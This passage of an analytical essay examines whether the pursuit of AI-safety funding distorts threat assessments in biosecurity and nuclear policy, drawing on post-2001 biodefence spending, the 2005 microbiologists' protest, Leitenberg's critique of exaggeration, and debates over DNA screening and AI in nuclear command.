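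Several of the people criticised replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. A co-author of the policy paper accepted some of the criticism about the quality of its biological sources. Others pointed to a footnote saying that the paper was not calling existing models too risky. An author of a later SecureBio study conceded some points. A SecureBio employee explained that researchers sometimes hold back their strongest evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. An employee of another group funded by Open Philanthropy said that the funder almost never told it what to study.

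The defence of keeping evidence secret is reasonable but hard for outsiders to accept. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants a law based on hidden evidence should be especially rigorous in public, for example by paying critics to examine the work. The charge about funding looks weaker, because funders have not always got alarming answers. Politico reported that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but RAND published its null result in January 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, helped pay for the Active Site trial, whose main result gave little support to the companies' warnings. Funders may still influence which questions researchers ask.

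### Donor-funded advisers and the charge of fearmongering

Politico made the funding a political story with a series by Brendan Bordelon that began in late 2023. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* outlines the series, which examined groups connected to AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that these advisers drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing and towards speculative disasters, and that the rules they favoured might help the leading AI companies.

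The programme covered biosecurity as well as AI. Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded $2,869,940 for that year's technology policy fellows and filed the grant under both subjects. The arrangement was not secret, since Open Philanthropy had published the names of the first 15 fellows and where they would work. Horizon replied that its donors do not choose its fellows or direct their advice. That answers the charge that a donor was giving orders, but a funder can still make two subjects more prominent in Washington by paying for experts on them. The criticism continued into Trump's second term, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected Horizon to the debate over chip exports.

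Other critics accused the AI companies of frightening people to shape regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of this argument in 2023. The Decoder reported that he thought the risks of open models were overstated and that regulating them would hand control of AI to a few corporations. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". LeCun repeated his accusation a month later, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign.

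Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had no interest in harming start-ups, many of which were its customers. He pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic supported applied its main duties only to large developers. LeCun also had an interest in the debate, since Meta was giving away models that strict rules might have restricted.

On biology, Anthropic has described Sonnet 5's help as limited and warned readers against treating its five misuse cases as an imminent threat. It would have had little reason to do either if it wanted only to frighten people. But Anthropic sells safety as part of its brand, and outsiders cannot see most of the data behind its judgments. Independent trials would answer the accusation of fearmongering better than further assurances from the company.

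### Whether biosecurity has paid for the doubts

Most of this criticism was about AI regulation. 1a3orn objected to banning open models, the Washington Examiner wrote about chip exports, and Sacks attacked Anthropic's lobbying. None of them argued against DNA screening or disease surveillance.

In a December 2023 letter, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties urged NIST to take care when funding AI safety research, and complained that much of the field's work was self-referential. RAND had reportedly been in line for some of that money. A month later, Mouton and colleagues cited the letter as a reason to do more rigorous experiments. Despite its doubts, the committee supported NIST's work on biology, and in July 2026 its new chairman welcomed House passage of the bill on DNA screening standards.

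The best-known setbacks in biosecurity since 2023 have explanations other than doubts about AI. Arguments over COVID-19 and federal spending weakened pandemic preparedness. Trump put the first mandatory screening rule in doubt when he withdrew Biden's AI order, but his AI plan recommended screening in July 2025. These events do not settle whether doubts about AI have caused biosecurity to lose a bill, a budget or an institution. A legislator could have quietly declined to sponsor a bill, or a donor could have turned down a proposal, because of those doubts without saying so.

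Many specialists are still worried, which may also explain why there has been no obvious revolt. Bettelheim and Owens cite an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts, about 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years. The question combined current and expected risk, and the survey measured expert opinion, not how much AI actually helps someone develop a bioweapon. But advocates are unlikely to face a backlash while most of their audience shares their view.

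### Screening if AI adds little

Supporters of DNA screening can argue that it would be worth having even if AI gave attackers no help. Some critics of the AI evidence have made points that support this argument. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn suggested that access to DNA synthesis might be a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge, and compared DNA synthesis to refined uranium, which governments control instead of censoring physics textbooks. If that is right, checking DNA orders would still be useful even if chatbots add little information. Sayash Kapoor, one of the sceptical reviewers of 2024, signed the June 2026 open letter in favour of mandatory screening.

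Whether the defence succeeds depends on how much harm screening would prevent without AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that screening costs $60 million a year and would prevent an average of $200 million of harm. It is then worth having whether AI doubles the danger or leaves it unchanged. If it would prevent only $40 million, it is worth having only if AI raises the danger by more than half, so the decision depends on the disputed size of AI's uplift.

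Nobody knows the true size of the threat. Mouton and colleagues counted biological weapons in only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. On that record alone, screening would prevent very little, so its value lies almost entirely in stopping a catastrophe that has not happened. Estimates of such a catastrophe are mostly guesswork. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* suggests that open models able to help amateurs significantly might cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average. That figure is based on a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, and its author calls it quite uncertain. A laboratory trial can improve one part of such an estimate, but it cannot measure how many people want to start a pandemic.

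Even so, the case for basic screening looks strong without AI. Scientists had rebuilt dangerous viruses before modern chatbots existed, and most DNA companies already screen, so a common rule would mainly add to the costs of those that do not. The case for more expensive measures is weaker without AI. Checking for AI-designed sequences, for example, makes sense only if design software can produce them. The evidence that it can comes from the work by Microsoft and its partners, not from trials of chatbots, so a study finding that chatbots add little risk would not weaken the argument for these checks.

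Advocates who led with AI will find this defence easier to use if they made it from the start. The organisers of the June 2026 letter did so by stating that support for screening did not depend on a view of AI. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, took a riskier approach by using Anthropic's misuse cases to draw attention to gaps in DNA screening and in the rules for dangerous research. Those gaps would remain even if every case turned out to be innocent, but a reader who came to distrust Anthropic might dismiss the whole argument.

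A group that first mentions the older reasons for screening after its AI claims have failed will look as though it always wanted the rule and was searching for an excuse. It can answer that federal advice recommended screening in 2006 and 2010, long before today's language models existed. Teams set up to test AI models for biological dangers have no such earlier case for their work. If language models turned out to give attackers little help, those teams could take credit for finding that out, but they would struggle to justify the same budget.

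## How the pursuit of AI funding can distort threat assessments

A team whose budget depends on a danger has a reason to keep finding it. But threat assessments can also go wrong when nobody exaggerates, because funding affects which dangers people study. If donors and agencies pay mainly for work on AI, officials may learn much more about AI-enabled attacks than about older dangers that could be just as serious. Something like this may have happened in American biodefence after 2001, when a sudden rise in spending led microbiologists to argue about its effect on their field.

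### From a grant call to an official's briefing

The pursuit of AI funding could distort threat assessments through a feedback loop. A funder issues a call that favours AI, and researchers who might have studied laboratory accidents or missile alert levels propose AI projects instead. As their papers, workshops and exercises accumulate, officials treat the amount of work on AI as a sign of how dangerous AI is, which encourages funders to issue another call. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because researchers need salaries and a busy official can reasonably assume that experts study what worries them most.

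Funders do issue such calls, as Carnegie did for nuclear work in 2025, but researchers may be harder to persuade to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH data on targeted grants and found that getting a scientist to take up even a slightly different topic required a substantial amount of money. Myers also found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Think tanks probably change topics for funding more readily than laboratories do, because a policy analyst can start writing about AI after some reading, while scientists who rely on NIH may need new equipment and staff.

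In February 2025 Herb Lin of Stanford University asked the Perplexity chatbot for publications on AI and nuclear weapons since 2022 and got several hundred. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin set aside articles about the US military's views and about arms control, and found that most of the rest took a negative view of AI. He thought they covered only a small part of what analysts should be discussing. Even hundreds of papers are weak evidence of danger if many of them were written for the same few funding calls.

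The last step has the least evidence. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005), published by the US Army War College, gives one example. American officials and experts often warned about bioterrorism in the late 1990s. The man who directed the World Trade Center in 2001 recalled that security advisers had told him the threat was chemical and biological, so he bought protective suits and training for his security staff, but the attackers used aircraft. He had responded sensibly to the advice, and one anecdote cannot show how often officials are misled in this way.

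### American biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. According to Leitenberg, federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in the 2001 financial year to an estimated $7.5 billion in 2005. Douglas Lovelace, who ran the institute that published Leitenberg's study, wrote in its foreword that the government had committed almost $30 billion in four years with virtually no threat analysis. Congressional auditors had complained in 1999 that no such analysis existed.

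The attack that prompted this spending turned out to be poor evidence of what terrorists could do. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers a laboratory like his vastly more capable than any terrorist group. Leitenberg had warned in 2005 that nobody could judge the significance of the letters until investigators identified the sender.

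Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH. NIAID's biodefence budget grew from $42 million in 2001 to about $1.66 billion in 2005, or from 2% to 39% of its total budget.

In March 2005 the journal Science published a protest by 758 microbiologists. Altman, Bassler and colleagues (2005), in *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni*, told the director of NIH that he was neglecting research of high public health importance. They had counted NIAID grants in selected areas of bacteriology before and after the change in priorities:

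| Subject of grant | 1996 to 2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bioweapon agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many |
| Model microbes used in basic research | 490 | 289 | 41% fewer |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | 27% fewer |

The signatories had held NIH grants or served on its review committees, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. They knew the system well, but many also stood to gain if the money moved back. The main organiser was Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who signed the open letter on DNA screening 21 years later. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 NIH scientists also joined the criticism and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers.

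Less than two weeks after the letter appeared, NIAID published a rebuttal, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). NIAID mainly argued that the biodefence money was extra. The government had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on this research, and would have given the money to the Defense Department or Homeland Security if NIH had not received it. NIAID's budget for everything else had grown by more than half since 2000.

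NIAID also found faults in the count. The signatories had looked at grants from four review panels, although about 30 handled bacterial physiology by 2004. They had searched a database by words in project summaries, so a search for "plague" also returned grants for work on other organisms. They had also compared a five-year period with one eight months shorter.

The unequal periods explain only part of the decline. If awards had continued at the same pace for the missing eight months, grants for model microbes would still have fallen by about 32%, and grants for other disease-causing microbes by about 16%. The small number of panels is a more serious problem, since applicants may have applied through other panels. NIAID's records show 3,168 research project grants outside biodefence in 2000, 3,478 in 2003 and an estimated 3,280 in 2005. The institute attributed the recent fall to rising costs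 and a flat budget. But these totals cover every field it funds, including AIDS, so a loss in basic bacteriology might not show up in them. A graph in the reply showed awards for bacterial physiology rising, but did not separate biodefence from other work.

NIAID had a good answer to the charge that biodefence had consumed its existing budget, but a weaker one to the complaint about priorities, because even extra money can go to the wrong subject.

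Some of the apparent shift toward biodefence research was relabelling. In 2003, NIAID moved many studies of anthrax and plague from general microbiology funds to the biodefence budget. Biodefence money also paid for work on influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and salmonella, which make people ill without a deliberate attack. Anyone who judged the field by its biodefence grants would therefore have overestimated how much the research had changed.

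Leitenberg argued that direct spending could always buy such side benefits for a fraction of the cost. He was right in principle, but Congress had not offered microbiologists $1.5 billion a year to study salmonella directly. Other fields gained in the same way. Looking back after ten years, Scientific American described how one government scientist's work on damaged DNA had grown into a large research group, while American expertise developed after the attacks helped to identify victims of disasters and atrocities abroad.

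After 2002, the number of papers on dangerous pathogens rose more slowly than funding for the research. *Pathogen Security*, a review of laboratory security rules, reports a study by Dias and colleagues that found 17 anthrax papers per million dollars of funding before 2002 and three afterwards. The figure fell from 14 to six for Ebola, and from 26 to 17 for a bacterium outside the new security rules, so those rules cannot explain the whole decline. Dias and colleagues regarded their data as soft, and some of the money may have paid for new laboratories. Still, an official who looked at budgets would have seen a much bigger change in the field than one who counted papers.

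### Leitenberg's charge of exaggeration

Leitenberg objected to the threat assessment itself, not just to how NIH spent its money, as the microbiologists had. He wrote that people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk of bioterrorism for a decade, and that an "edifice" of institutes, programmes, conferences and publicists kept the exaggeration going. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) welcomed his study as a "much-needed antidote".

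His best evidence came from the exercises that officials used to rehearse an attack. In Dark Winter, held in June 2001, each person with smallpox infected 10 others, although the historical average was three. By the third round of infection, one initial case leads to 1,000 new cases at the higher rate and 27 at the lower one. The players therefore had almost no chance of containing the outbreak.

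The January 2005 exercise Atlantic Storm used the historical rate but assumed that a small al-Qaida splinter group had produced smallpox as a dry powder. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, said that even the Soviets had neither wanted nor been able to make this powder. As far as Leitenberg could tell, no journalist who covered the exercise questioned whether terrorists could make it.

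Defenders could reply that exercises test the response to an attack and do not predict one. Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity specialist, made a stronger argument to Congress in 2005. He said that defences take years to build, so a government should prepare for what terrorists will be able to do as technology spreads, which he thought would inevitably include such weapons. Leitenberg answered that "inevitably" could mean much longer than several years. The disagreement about AI and biology today is much the same.

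Leitenberg thought the exaggeration did harm in two ways. First, it led to the neglect of natural disease. NIH was due to receive $1.76 billion for biodefence research in 2006 but planned to spend only $120 million on influenza, which killed about 36,000 Americans in an average year. (The categories overlapped, since biodefence money also supported some influenza research.) Second, it drew terrorists' attention to biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaida's leaders became interested in them after American officials described in public how easy they were to make. Groups that publicise the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons run the same risk.

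He showed that officials had relied on implausible assumptions, but not that they meant to mislead. He reported that some people defended exaggeration as the only way to get governments to prepare. Some of the preparations proved useful. A federal agency created in 2006 to develop drugs and vaccines against biological threats later helped pay for several COVID-19 vaccines. No terrorist group has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack in the two decades since he wrote. That fits his view, but a long period without a rare catastrophe doesn't show that one is impossible.

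### AI and the older gaps in biosecurity

CSET raised the same worry soon after President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Its explainer on AI and biological risk warned that attention to AI alone "may detract from existing, foundational biosecurity gaps". Even non-experts can already find the basic information and materials to cause harm without AI. One gap was that federal policies on gain-of-function research did not clearly define which experiments were risky. A clearer definition would help control both AI-designed and ordinary pathogens.

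CSET was warning of something that might happen. So far, work on that gap has continued, with new White House policies on high-risk research in 2024 and 2026. AI can even draw attention to an old weakness. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity at the FBI, contributed to the 2010 guidance on DNA screening. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he wrote that its drafters had to consider what people were ordering and why. They knew more about dangerous sequences than about customers, so they did much less to address intent. If he could start again, he would bring in people who understand logistics and how sellers deal with buyers. The article's title mentions AI, but this advice would have applied equally in 2010.

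A more fundamental criticism is that analysts tend to draw conclusions about a whole weapon from a single variable, such as access to instructions, or a single stage, such as designing the organism. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes this argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal. She writes that analysts have made this mistake since the 1980s with each new technology that seemed to make expertise unnecessary. It has led to costly and ineffective programmes, including several biosecurity projects after 2001.

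Her main example is the Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Its staff received samples and extensive written protocols from the institute that had designed the weapon, but needed five years to produce it. They succeeded only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them and long testing had adapted the process to the new site.

Studying only one stage of a weapons project can mislead an analyst about how much danger AI adds. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project has five stages and a 50% chance of success at each, which makes its overall chance about 3%. If AI made one stage certain to succeed, the overall chance would double to about 6%, and an analyst who studied only that stage would greatly overstate the danger. If AI instead raised the chance at every stage to 60%, the overall chance would reach about 8%, and an analyst who found only a small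 improvement at one stage might understate the danger. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's method is therefore sound whether or not she is right that AI adds little.

Her evidence comes mostly from state programmes that wanted weapons in large quantities. The SecureBio researchers who dispute the importance of hands-on skill argue that a small group might attempt something simpler. She recommends observing what scientists can do with AI in a laboratory before writing new rules. Active Site's trial did this with beginners, but it covered only part of the process.

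### The nuclear debate after ChatGPT

Nuclear specialists have a similar complaint about chatbots. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) links growing worry about AI in nuclear decisions to the spread and rapid progress of large language models. But nuclear command, control and communications systems used other forms of AI long before ChatGPT, as nuclear policy director Sylvia Mishra explained in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025).

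Lin calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a "misleading caricature", since nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. He prefers to discuss AI together with the weapons it might affect. Missiles in fixed silos, for example, are vulnerable to a first strike, so a president might have to launch them on warning or lose them. A false alarm from an AI system or an older computer could then start a nuclear war. Eliminating those missiles would reduce the danger without any change to AI. Lin takes no position on whether to do so, but an analyst with a grant to study AI might never raise the question.

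Fear of a machine launching missiles can also distract from less dramatic effects of AI. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI will matter most by changing how people reason about escalation and bargaining in a crisis. Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, raised a more basic concern in remarks to Politico, reported by Futurism. As far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

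### Dangers that specialists had neglected

A rush of work on AI may be a correction if the field had paid too little attention to it before. One speaker in ChinaTalk's discussion recalled that AI rarely featured in official nuclear documents before the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Despite the many papers about the danger, Mishra still sees little political action among nuclear-armed states and no international standards for using AI safely in nuclear systems.

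Lin, for all his impatience with the ChatGPT debate, describes several ways in which AI could increase nuclear risk:

- **Finding submarines.** Missile submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all. AI combined with better sensors might make them easier to locate, and tempt a rival to strike first.
- **Believing a false alarm.** In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an American warning computer and produced signs of an attack. Lin thinks an AI system that combined sensor data would almost certainly have believed it, because only someone who looked beyond the data could have recognised the mistake.
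- **Attacking satellites.** An AI system with authority to attack satellites in a conventional war might destroy some that also support nuclear forces. The other side could take this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

Two of these dangers, like those Shanahan stresses, can arise without AI in nuclear command and control. Traditional nuclear programmes may not cover conventional weapons and intelligence systems, and AI grants could be the most practical way to fund research on them.

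Biosecurity groups can make the same case with the 2026 test results, which are more worrying than those from 2023. A field that spent almost nothing on AI before then may already have had distorted priorities. Growth in AI work is therefore not a sign of distortion by itself, because it would occur whether a field was correcting past neglect or following a trend.

### When AI grants are worth the distortion

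A group can accept some distortion and still do more good, because AI grants may increase its total budget. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group spends 10 units a year on its established work, and each unit does 1 unit of good. After it adopts AI framing, its budget rises from 10 units to 16, but donors reserve 8 of those for AI projects. If each unit of AI spending does *v* units of good, the group now does 8 + 8*v* units, which is more than 10 if *v* exceeds 0.25.

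If the budget rises only to 12, with half reserved for AI, the group does 6 + 6*v*, so it gains only if *v* exceeds 0.67.

| Total budget | Established work | AI projects | Lowest *v* for a gain | Good done if *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | none needed | 10 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 0.25 | 12 |

At a *v* of 0.5, the group with 16 units gains 2, and the group with 12 loses 1 despite its extra money. A 25% chance of a backlash that loses the first group 8 units would cancel its gain, because the expected loss is also 2. If AI projects were as valuable as the established work, the group would gain 6, and AI framing would be worth the risk unless a backlash was more than 75% likely.

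The group has to estimate *v* from threat assessments, which AI grants may also have funded. If the assessments lead it to estimate *v* at 0.5 when the true figure is 0.2, it would expect to gain 2 units of good but would actually lose 0.4. The group could also underestimate *v*. If AI has created a danger that nobody else is working on, *v* could be greater than 1, and a group that dismissed AI as a fad would miss the most useful work available.

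The result for the whole field also depends on where the money came from. If a donor would otherwise have given the extra 6 units to another group doing work of full value, the two groups together would have done 16 units of good. With AI framing and a *v* of 0.5, they do 12, though the first group would still report a success in its annual report.

### Signs of distortion

The easiest sign of distortion to check for is the lack of a no-AI baseline, which can be either the danger that would exist without AI or what a solution without AI could achieve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the report of a workshop with 30 specialists, found no agreed American metrics for comparing AI in these systems with other options. For example, supporters of AI say it could give a president more time to decide, but nobody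 had compared it with changes in doctrine or simpler technology that might do the same with less risk. An AI grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for the workshop, and the report still called for comparisons with non-AI alternatives.

Biosecurity researchers' larger trials now include a comparison group that can use only the internet. These trials can measure how much a model helps with a task, but officials also need to know how likely an attack was to begin with, because a modest increase in a large danger may deserve more money than a doubling of a tiny one.

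Another sign is spending that grows while estimates of the threat fall. Leitenberg found that official American estimates of the number of countries with offensive biological weapons programmes fell by between a quarter and a third from a peak of 13 in 2001, while biodefence budgets were rising sharply. Officials had no proper assessment of the threat from terrorists either, though they could cite it as the reason for the spending. Assessments of AI's biological risks have followed the evidence more closely. RAND reported no significant effect from AI in early 2024, when alarm was widespread, and Anthropic judged the risk to be more serious as its models improved.

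Distortion should also cause older work to decline. There is little sign of this among nuclear donors, since only two of the 31 grants in Carnegie's and the consortium's recent rounds were about AI. The same count for biosecurity would be more informative, because that field relies more on AI in its appeals for money. The count would need to follow the same subjects over equal periods and across all of a funder's programmes, which the microbiologists of 2005 did not do. It would also need to sort grants by the work they fund, since a project on wastewater or air filters may now have AI in its title.
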